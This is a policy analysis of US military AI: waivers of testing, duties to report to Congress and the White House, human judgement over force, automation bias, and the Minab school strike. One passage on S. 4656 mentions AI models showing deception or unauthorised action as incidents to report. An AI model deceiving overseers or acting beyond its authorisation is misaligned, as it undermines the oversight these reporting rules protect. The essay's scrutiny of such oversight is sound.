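In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that talk of an AI arms race is lowering the standard that military systems have to meet. Their main example was Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk during the Cold War arms race with the Soviet Union. Engineers use the term *risk threshold* for the level of risk above which somebody must act to reduce it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a ceiling of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

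AI has no agreed ceiling of this kind, so, Khlaaf and Myers West argued, the companies and engineers who want to deploy it end up deciding what is safe enough. They also warned that poorly tested models would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit, harming the security that speed is supposed to protect. The later January strategy fits much of their account, because it ranks delay as the greater danger without stating how often a model may be wrong. But the defence secretary, a political appointee answerable to an elected president, set that ranking, so their complaint that technologists decide what is safe applies less well here than their complaint about the missing ceiling.

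The nuclear comparison is also limited because Starr's ceiling was meant for civilians living with power stations, whereas soldiers under attack already face a much higher risk of death. A weapon that fails one time in ten may be the safest option they have. The Pentagon's best argument is that delay also causes deaths. In the corrected memo on drones, Hegseth wrote that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions", and unauthorised drones have recently flown over American bases in growing numbers.

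An invented example shows when this argument works. One armed drone a week attacks a base that has no other defence, and each kills one soldier on average. A new gun would stop half of them, but a full test takes 20 weeks, so waiting for it would mean about 10 more deaths. The gun has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter carrying 12 people during those weeks. Fielding it untested would therefore cause 1.2 deaths on average, far fewer than waiting. But the delay from a one-week trial against friendly aircraft would cause only half a death on average. If the trial reliably reveals the flaw, so that the crew can hold fire when helicopters are near, it is better than either skipping the tests or completing them all first. Nobody would know the 10 percent figure in advance, which is another reason to run the short trial.

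The case for fielding a system quickly is much weaker when people can manage without it. Analysts can keep choosing targets while engineers test software that would help them work faster. Errors in such software also add up quickly. Kane and Chaudhry, citing *The Washington Post*, wrote that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If one in a hundred had been wrong, officers would have had ten bad targets to catch in a day.

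Testing can be faster than the Pentagon's critics and its leaders sometimes assume. GAO concluded that the Pentagon could buy weapons faster and improve its tests by adopting the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated short rounds, use digital models of the product and collect users' comments throughout. The Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases already contained some of these practices, but its rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which called for the Navy to plan formally for continuous comments from users.

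## What exceptions do to reporting

A test that finds a fault is useful only if the result reaches someone who can fix or withdraw the system. US law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives senior review of an autonomous weapon. For most other military AI, and for faults that appear after a system is fielded, internal rules and secrecy largely determine who finds out.

### Where a report can stop

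If the recognition software on a fleet of drones begins to mistake fuel lorries for missile launchers, the operators will probably notice first. Their commander can stop using the software the same day, but only in that unit. The office that bought the drones can warn other units, and the Pentagon's leaders can withdraw the software everywhere. The White House and Congress can press those leaders for an explanation, the supplier can fix the fault, and the public can ask why testers missed it.

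The report can stop at any of these steps for ordinary reasons. According to GAO, the Pentagon sets AI guidance centrally but leaves each service and agency to carry it out, so a problem found in the Army does not automatically reach the Navy. Military Times reported that officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had run into difficulties while the council on responsible AI was not meeting, and that more collaboration could have helped. Some faults are never reported because they are easy to miss when nobody monitors the system after deployment.

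NSPM-11 requires agency heads to report contractor waivers to two presidential advisers, but its public text doesn't require anyone to report a fault. The public text defines "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions and attacks, but never uses the term. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex may use it. The memorandum also orders a new policy on AI in national security systems that includes "reporting requirements", so a duty to report faults could appear there.

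People without clearance can't read a classified report, and they may include the engineers who wrote the software. Members of Congress who have read a secret notice can't discuss it in public. Officials can also withhold unclassified documents, as they did with the targeting doctrine they revised in April 2026. Earlier editions had appeared online, but the only one now public dates from 2018, according to NDTV. The public therefore gets most of its information from leaks, audits and lawsuits, such as the suit that led to the release of the AI companies' contract papers.

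### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Two provisions of the annual defence acts, known as NDAAs, require reports on autonomous weapons. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, contains the text of the first. The defence secretary must report by 31 December each year from 2025 to 2029 to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved, those they did not approve, those still under review and those that received a waiver of the review. The secretary must give the dates of approvals and waivers but need not give reasons for them.

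The second provision does require an explanation. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the same committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09, giving the rationale, a description of the weapon or technology and the waiver's anticipated duration. The duty has no end date and also covers "any successor directive", so it would still apply if the Pentagon reissued the policy under another number.

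Section 1061 also added legal reviews to the yearly report, which must now list any weapon for which a legal review was waived. The directive's own waiver does not cover the final legal review, so a report that listed a waiver of that review would show the committees that officials had gone further than the 2023 text allows.

| | Section 1066 report | Section 1061 notice | S. 4656 incident notice (proposed) |
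|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review or not approved | Any waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Security breaches, serious flaws and worrying model behaviour |
| Recipients | Armed services and appropriations committees | Armed services and appropriations committees | Armed services committees |
| Deadline | 31 December each year | 30 days after the waiver | 7 days after the Pentagon learns of the incident |
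| Explanation | None | Rationale and anticipated duration | Suspected cause, likely impact and response, as far as known |
| Ends | 2029 | No end date | No end date |
| Secrecy | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | Pentagon procedures protect classified details |

Congress can still lose track of a long waiver. If the deputy secretary waived a drone's review in March 2026 for an expected six months, the committees would receive a notice by April and see the drone in the report due that December. If the waiver continued into 2028, section 1061 would require no update, and each later annual report would cover only the time since the previous one. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, proposed that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its stated period, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

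The reports also show that a review took place, but not how thorough it was. In June 2026, Representative Ilhan Omar proposed adding an assessment of how officials review these weapons (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*). Neither provision restricts what the deputy secretary may waive. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, called section 1061 a "small but critical step" because it gives Congress information without limiting the waivers.

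If the deputy secretary had waived a review on 28 February 2026, when the Iran campaign began, the notice could have arrived as late as 30 March, because the 30-day limit runs from the waiver. Congress has set a much shorter deadline for cyber weapons. The secretary must notify the same committees within 48 hours of using one, according to PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons* (2026). Congress would learn of a waiver granted before development long before anyone could fire the weapon, but it might not learn of one granted in the middle of a campaign until after the first strikes.

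No notification under section 1061 is publicly known. The law requires the notice to be unclassified but does not require the Pentagon to publish it, so the committees could have received several. The first annual report was due on 31 December 2025. Almost three months later, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

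Congress should also know more than the public about the new version of Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 251 of the FY2024 defence act requires the secretary to tell the committees about any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. If the Pentagon met the president's deadline of 3 September, that notice was due by 3 October.

### Telling the White House or telling Congress

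The two advisers who receive contractor waivers under NSPM-11 can act faster than Congress. They can telephone the agency head, and the president can end an exception the same day on their advice. But they work for the president whose policy the agency is carrying out, and they have little reason to publicise a waiver that would embarrass him. Outsiders would probably never learn that an adviser had objected.

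Congress cannot cancel a waiver without passing a law, which the president may veto. Its committees rely on slower tools, such as letters, hearings, requests for briefings and control over the Pentagon's budget. They can also put pressure on individual officials who delay. For example, the Senate's version of the FY2027 defence bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet certain objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

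Committees can also request audits. GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI was requested in a 2024 Senate report. It took about two years, which would be too slow to stop a bad waiver, but the public could read the result. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

These tools work poorly when Congress does not know it should use them. In the FY2026 act, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026 but did not require anyone to confirm that it had. By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public information on whether the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on it.

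The White House is the better recipient of exception notices when one dangerous exception has to end quickly. Congress is better placed to see that exceptions have become routine, because its committees can compare notices over several years and do not answer to the president. That advantage depends on members questioning a president of their own party, which some will not do.

### Incidents, suppliers and classified networks

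Faults can go unreported as well as waivers, including faults the Pentagon discovers after fully testing a system and fielding it without any exception. The House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 4 June 2026 that would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The proposal suggests that the department lacks such a programme now.

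The most detailed proposal is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June. It would require the Pentagon to write incident reporting into its AI contracts. Suppliers of *frontier* models, large models that the secretary has designated as important to national security, would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, spying by a foreign adversary, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or unauthorised action.

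The report would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. The secretary would then pass it to six other recipients, including the contracting officer, the Chief Digital and AI Office, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command. Units that use the model would receive it only if the secretary chose to add them.

The bill leaves two sizeable gaps in reporting. First, the secretary decides which models count as frontier models, so the Pentagon could exempt a supplier by not designating its model. Second, apart from a few listed dangers, a behaviour is reportable only if it poses a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's own operations, personnel or systems. A model that mistakes fuel lorries for launchers could kill foreign civilians, and officials would have to decide whether the error also endangered operations.

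S. 4656 is still in the Senate Armed Services Committee. A related bill, S. 5601, which Gillibrand and Banks introduced on 29 September, is also in committee. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes S. 5601 as a mixture of new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. It has the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines as S. 4656 but concentrates on theft, sabotage and insider threats (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). Congress could still enact some of these ideas through the FY2027 defence bill. That bill's contents seemed unsettled in early December, when the Pentagon was planning to work with Congress that month on proposals for a new autonomous warfare command (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*).

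S. 4656 would not require the Pentagon to tell a supplier about a fault, and the supplier may be unable to see what the Pentagon types into the supplier's model, as is the case for Anthropic with Claude. The bill's reporting deadline for contractors starts when they discover an incident, so suppliers would mostly report what they find in their laboratories or hear from civilian customers, while the Pentagon would know about failures in the field.

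The Pentagon has good reasons to keep its prompts private, since a list of an analyst's questions can reveal a planned operation. Its rules for AI coding tools, in force since 8 September, require suppliers to guarantee that they will not share government prompts or use them to train outside models. The Pentagon keeps the right to audit use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules cover software development, not targeting, but a similar arrangement on a classified network would leave the supplier relying on its customer to learn of mistakes.

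Without that news, the supplier may train the same error into its next version, and the Pentagon would receive it again with the update. A report that describes the fault but omits the mission would often be enough to prevent this, though it would still need protection because an enemy could exploit a known weakness. State law may also discourage officials from sharing, because telling a frontier developer about a loss of control that killed someone could start the developer's deadline for reporting it to a state government.

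### When the exception also lifts the record

An exception can suspend a safety duty but still require officials to report its use. Under S. 4656, the secretary would normally notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a new category of high-consequence AI, such as software that recommends targets for lethal strikes. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead notify them up to 48 hours after deployment and would have to explain the circumstances. Congress would lose the chance to object beforehand, but it would learn of the deployment and could judge whether the circumstances justified the late notice.

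The Department of Homeland Security's waiver power is far broader, but MeriTalk reported that it also leaves a written record of the reasons, which an inspector could read later. If a clause required targeting software to log its recommendations "unless logging would interfere with operations", a unit that relied on the exception would leave no log, and possibly no note that it had used it.

Suppose a ministry fields 80 AI systems and waives testing for 20 of them. Over two years, 4 of the 20 untested systems fail seriously, compared with 3 of the 60 tested ones. The failure rates are 20 percent and 5 percent, which is a reason to grant fewer waivers but doesn't prove that skipping tests caused the extra failures. The numbers are small, and the ministry may have rushed the untested systems into its hardest fighting, though an analyst could check for that using the dates and reasons on the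 waivers. If nobody had recorded the waivers, the ministry would know only that 7 of its 80 systems had failed, or about 9 percent. If nobody had recorded the failures either, the ministry might conclude that skipping tests was safe.

Investigators can rarely reconstruct evidence of what an AI model did. If the supplier has since replaced the model, they cannot rerun it unless someone kept the old version and the data it received. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The account NDTV carried does not link the strike to AI, but an investigator who wanted to rule AI out would need to know which systems the planners used and what those systems proposed.

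S. 4656 would make logging and record retention a condition of approving high-consequence AI, but only "as appropriate to the application", so officials could decide that some uses need little of either. The Pentagon's September software rules are narrower but stricter, and require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

Some limits on records are reasonable. A drone that transmits its log may reveal its position, and an enemy who captures an unencrypted log may learn what the software can recognise. These dangers justify storing the log on board, encrypting it and collecting it after the mission. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the unit loses its log but can still record which software version the drone carried and who approved the flight.

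## What exceptions do to human control over force

A log can show that an officer approved a strike, but not that the officer had the time and information to refuse. American policy describes human judgement over force so loosely that commanders rarely need an exception. The policy also does not cover much of the software that now influences targeting, because the Pentagon does not class it as a weapon.

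### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The phrase comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow such judgement "over the use of force". Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls easily, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off.

The duty to allow human judgement applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can comply if it lets a commander exercise judgement, whether or not anyone does so in practice. Commanders have a separate duty to use weapons with "appropriate care", a standard that is no more precise. The required judgement is about "the use of force", which can mean the decision to launch a mission and need not cover each target. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require someone to watch every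 weapon after launch.

No general rule in US policy requires a person to approve each strike. The rules of engagement for a particular operation may require it, but commanders can relax those rules as the operation changes, and they seldom publish them. Because the directive has never required approval of each strike, officials don't need a waiver to go without it.

The vagueness appears to be deliberate. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 drafters again left the phrase unexplained, and CNAS (2023) called it a centrepiece of the American position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Campaigners there want "meaningful human control", which is more demanding because it suggests that someone can still affect what a weapon does after launch, whereas an officer can finish exercising judgement before it takes off. Like the UN draft's "context-appropriate" wording, the American phrase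 can suit very different weapons, but an officer cannot learn from it which kind of supervision each one needs.

Even this standard binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

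People can control a weapon by approving each attack, by supervising it with the power to stop an attack, or by setting limits in advance. Soldiers call the first arrangement having a human *in the loop* and the second having a human *on the loop*. If the operator is too busy to respond, an attack can go ahead under the second arrangement but not the first.

Suppose an officer is responsible for ten drones that are looking for rocket launchers, and needs 15 seconds to check a picture. Three drones report a launcher at the same moment. If each drone must wait for approval, the officer gives the third answer after 45 seconds, by which time the launcher may have moved. If each drone instead attacks after 20 seconds unless the officer stops it, the officer can check only the first picture in time, and the other two drones attack unchecked. Overloading the officer therefore leads to missed targets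 when drones need approval and to unchecked strikes when they are only supervised.

Under the third arrangement, the officer chooses the area, the time and the type of target beforehand, and the drones attack whatever fits. The officer examines none of the three pictures, so the quality of the decision depends on what the officer knew before launch. If a farmer's lorry resembles a launcher, only the software's accuracy and the choice of area protect the farmer. OpenAI's principles for military work and British policy both accept this form of control.

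The directive's categories only roughly match these arrangements. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a whole formation of tanks at once, so one decision can lead to thirty explosions. The semi-autonomous category also includes homing missiles that find their target after launch. For these, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the missile's sensor detects only the chosen target, so the operator may approve the launch without seeing what the missile will hit.

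Jamming is the best military argument for setting limits in advance, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval. The labour needed to operate drones is another argument. CSIS estimated that a typical strike by one small Ukrainian or Russian drone takes three to six people, and that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. An army with many more drones than crews cannot examine every attack unless it leaves some drones on the ground. Even so, CSIS found that nobody had yet fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia had come closest.

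### Software that counts as no weapon

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. It therefore normally excludes a headquarters program that finds and ranks targets, because an officer decides whether to strike and a separate aircraft drops the bomb.

The directive covers target identification and ranking when a weapon does the work. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies potential targets, cues them to an operator or prioritizes those already selected. The services must therefore test a target-ranking program realistically, train its users and make its interface understandable if it is built into a tank's gunsight. The directive imposes none of these duties if the program runs on a headquarters server, where a mistake could affect hundreds of strikes instead of one tank's fire. The rescinded 2024 framework required testing and human oversight for such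 software when its use was high-impact.

The distinction between advising and deciding was easier to defend when software only displayed a map. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them. Kane and Chaudhry credited Claude with generating and ranking targets, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An officer who receives a ranked list can still reject any entry, but is much less likely to consider a target that the software left off.

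CSIS's proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. Maven would stay outside that definition as long as a person approves its proposals. CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That description is much broader and might include a program that summarises intelligence reports. The narrower wording would leave today's decision-support software outside the definition, as it is now.

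A wider definition need not overwhelm the senior review, because the Pentagon could treat targeting software like semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt from that review but must still meet the other requirements. CSIS wants American forces to experiment with autonomy sooner, with evaluation built in.

Maven became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026, so the ordinary rules for buying software apply to it. Those rules don't specify how long an officer should spend on a target.

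### The tempo of the Iran campaign

Speed can reduce human control even when every approval rule stays in force. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven lets staff plan strikes in a single program, cutting hours or days of work to minutes.

Kane and Chaudhry cite a *Washington Post* figure of roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, citing Pentagon data published by Breaking Defense.

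The total is an average of about 342 strikes a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. The first-day figure works out to one target every 86 seconds. The two rates do not show that the campaign slowed after the first day, because a listed target may never be struck and a large one may be struck several times.

Neither rate measures how long anyone spent on a target, because many people can review targets at the same time. If each of the 1,000 targets took one officer two hours, about 167 officers could finish the list in a 12-hour shift. If each took five minutes, seven officers could. A large headquarters could staff either arrangement, and the published rate would be the same. Staff may also have examined many fixed sites months or years before the war, leaving only a final check for the first day. To estimate review time, an investigator would need the number of reviewers, the time each record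 was open, and the share of proposals the reviewers rejected, none of which the Pentagon has published.

A legal minimum review time might not change much. At the five seconds per target that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for autonomous weapons, one person could approve all 1,000 targets in 83 minutes.

Staff numbers better indicate how much scrutiny was possible. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, drawing on ProPublica's reporting, states that the Pentagon once had about 200 people working to prevent and assess civilian harm and has since eliminated around 90 percent of that work. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a handful of posts. These advisers did not have to clear every strike. But at the campaign's average rate, one adviser working a 12-hour day would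 have had about two minutes for each strike, and ten advisers dividing the strikes would have had about 21 minutes for each.

The cuts were part of a wider change. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported that in 2025 the administration ended the civilian-harm programme, which had called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel also described a lower authorisation level for lethal force and broader categories of target. When a more junior officer can approve a strike, a person still approves it, and nobody has waived a requirement. Lowering the authorisation level may be sensible when senior officers are a bottleneck, but the junior officer is likely to have less authority to question the target list.

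### Why reviewers defer to machines

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept what the machine proposes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students and a simple flight simulator. One group watched the gauges unaided, while a second group also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The gauges were always accurate, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to point out an event, the aided group responded about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the unaided group. Some aided participants also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both the gauges and their training.

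The students were not professional pilots and had nothing at stake in this laboratory task, so the percentages do not predict how often a targeting officer would miss an error. The comparison is still informative because both groups had the same correct gauges, and the group that also had the computer did worse, apparently because they stopped checking the gauges themselves. A human check on a machine adds less safety than it seems to if the checker relies on the machine to show where to look.

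In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice attributed to either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Trained officers may behave differently from these members of the public, but the results suggest that a short introductory course could make some users more deferential to AI. That is a concern for a department that has handed out chatbots so widely.

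Modern language models may strengthen the effect. Kane and Chaudhry warned that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates and a ranking could make operators defer too readily. They cited no experiment on targeting officers, and no public study shows how often officers rejected Maven's proposals during the Iran campaign. Even if one did, a very low rejection rate could mean either that the software was accurate or that nobody was really checking.

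Reviewers can resist this tendency if they have a separate source of information and a reason to use it. For example, a team could ask an analyst to identify the building in a recent photograph before showing the analyst the software's answer. This takes longer than approving a list, so it is one of the first steps a commander in a hurry would drop.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

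This would move the default from approval towards supervision, with the consequences for a busy officer shown in the drone example. How far it would move depends on what "actions" means. Software initiates an action when it sends a surveillance drone for a second look, which few people would object to, but also when it begins an attack. The doctrine as reported does not distinguish between the two. It is also a forecast in a chapter on the future, so it does not by itself authorise any weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply.

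The same document tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks and for obeying the law of war. It says that depending on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, which call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. Commanders are therefore responsible for avoiding over-reliance without a standard for recognising it, and they have an incentive to act quickly, since the doctrine presents faster operations as a benefit of AI.

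When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This describes current practice, so it does not contradict a doctrine about the future, but it does not bind future policymakers either. The assurance about human involvement covers only "critical" decisions, and the official did not say who decides which ones are critical. The claim about targets is also hard to reconcile with the directive, which has an exempt class for supervised weapons that select and engage incoming missiles. Presumably the official did not count those defences as AI.

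The Pentagon's assurance that a human is in the loop covers both a person who presses "approve" every 86 seconds and one who spends two hours on a target, so evidence about particular decisions matters more than the assurance.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were among the dead. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that American investigators had concluded in preliminary findings that the United States fired the missile. By September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

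Reports on the cause agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school and the compound were a single site in 2013, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected.

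CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for records that needed checking again, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly as the war began. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed that account, in which three people familiar with the matter described the decision and one said the information was obviously old. If the account is right, this was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the software flagged the records and people overrode it. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which was reasonable but left fixed sites such as the one struck largely unverified.

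Less is known about AI's part in the attack. In March *The New York Times* reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Semafor's sources that month blamed people, pointing out that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and no comparison with older images, had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But in October *The Straits Times* ("Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms") cited a Bloomberg News investigation, which reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

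That finding is second-hand, and the Pentagon had not released the investigators' report. The public account does not identify the AI system, what it did or how anyone relied on it too much. The investigators may have meant that staff trusted a ranked list without checking it, but they may have meant something else. Nobody has publicly established that an AI system selected the school as a target. The involvement of Maven or Claude elsewhere in the campaign would not establish this, and neither would the fact that MARS, one of the databases holding the old records, is an AI-powered platform.

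The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, while members of Congress were trying to force its release through the annual defence bill.

A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would probably not have saved the school, because commanders did approve strikes based on records that carried warnings. A rule requiring someone to compare each fixed target with a recent image before striking it might have saved the school. But that rule would also have slowed the opening attack, and the commanders who reportedly ignored the alerts would have had the same reason to seek an exception to it.

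More automation could help with this kind of check. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare proposed targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a tool could catch an old record that a tired analyst would miss, as long as commanders aren't allowed to dismiss its warnings just because they are in a hurry. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

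## Ways to write narrower exceptions

Drafters have tried to write exceptions that soldiers can use in a crisis but not every day. Two older cases, one about monuments and one about whales, show which wording worked. In 2026, several members of Congress tried to do the same for military AI.

### Monuments and "imperative" necessity

Article 4 of the 1954 Hague Convention forbids armies to attack cultural property or to use it in ways that invite attack, but a state may waive both duties where military necessity "imperatively requires" it. The convention does not define that phrase, and Article 4 does not specify who makes the decision, so a sergeant who wants to use a church tower as an observation post can claim necessity as easily as a general can.

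Article 11 is much narrower, but it protects only sites on a special register. The military necessity must be "unavoidable", and only the commander of a division or larger force can establish it. The site loses its immunity only while the necessity lasts, and the army must send its reasons in writing to an international commissioner. States registered very few sites, so nearly all sites fell under the looser clause.

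The Second Protocol of 1999 keeps the phrase "imperative military necessity" but sets out when it applies. An army may attack a protected building only if the building's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. For example, if enemy spotters occupy a church tower but smoke would blind them, the army cannot invoke the exception. The commander of a battalion (several hundred soldiers) or a larger force must make the decision, unless circumstances leave no choice but for a smaller unit to decide. This is a weak point because the smaller unit also judges the circumstances. The attacker must give a warning when it can.

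Investigators can check both conditions afterwards, and an intentional attack that breaches the Second Protocol is a crime. However, the United States joined the 1954 convention in 2009 but has not joined the protocol, so only the looser treaty binds American forces.

### Sonar and the long-planned emergency

The US Navy trains crews to find quiet submarines with mid-frequency sonar, which can disturb or injure whales and dolphins. It planned 14 large exercises off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009, and the executive branch exempted them from three environmental laws:

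- The deputy secretary of defense lifted the Marine Mammal Protection Act for two years, on the grounds of national defence. In return the Navy had to post lookouts, reduce the sonar's power when an animal came within 1,000 yards, and switch it off within 200.
- President George W. Bush lifted the Coastal Zone Management Act in January 2008, after a federal judge had imposed tighter limits. One of them required the Navy to switch off its sonar within 2,200 yards of an animal.
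- A White House council found "emergency circumstances" under the National Environmental Policy Act, which allowed the Navy to continue before it had finished a full study of the effects.

The Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years and had scheduled the exercises well in advance. The trial judge and the appeals court both rejected the Navy's claim of an emergency. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the two limits the Navy had challenged. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "military interests do not always trump other considerations", but deferred to senior officers on the value of realistic training and held that it outweighed the possible harm to the animals. The majority therefore never decided whether a long-planned exercise can be an emergency.

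High-level approval did not keep the Navy's sonar exemptions narrow, since a deputy secretary and a president granted two of them. The two-year limit also did little, because it covered the whole programme and so never forced anyone to reconsider. The conditions helped more, because even exempt ships had to switch off their sonar near whales. How strict those conditions should be was disputed. The Navy argued that a shutdown zone with a radius of 2,200 yards, which covers 121 times the area of one with a radius of 200 yards, would interrupt crews at critical moments.

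The lower courts could reject the claim of an emergency only because the exercises were public and somebody sued. A classified waiver for an AI system would rarely give anyone the chance to sue, so the clause itself has to provide for a reviewer.

### Bills with a waiver

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, on 17 March 2026. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, from monitoring people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and from using lethal autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The secretary of defense could waive only the autonomous weapons ban, and could not delegate that decision.

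The waiver is the most carefully drafted of those before Congress. The secretary must certify in writing that "extraordinary circumstances" require it, and that the weapon is no more likely to act against the commander's intent than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. Each waiver lasts up to a year. Congress must receive the certification, the test results and the planned area of use within five days, and again if the weapon changes substantially.

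The rule the secretary would be waiving is much weaker. What counts as "appropriate" already depends on the circumstances, so to use the waiver, he would have to authorise a level of human judgement that he could not call appropriate. It would be easier to declare the level appropriate and report nothing. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, described a ban on autonomous weapons killing "without human authorization". If the bill used those words, officials would need the waiver far more often, and Congress would hear about it. The Pentagon says it already complies with the limits the bill seeks, according to Newswav.

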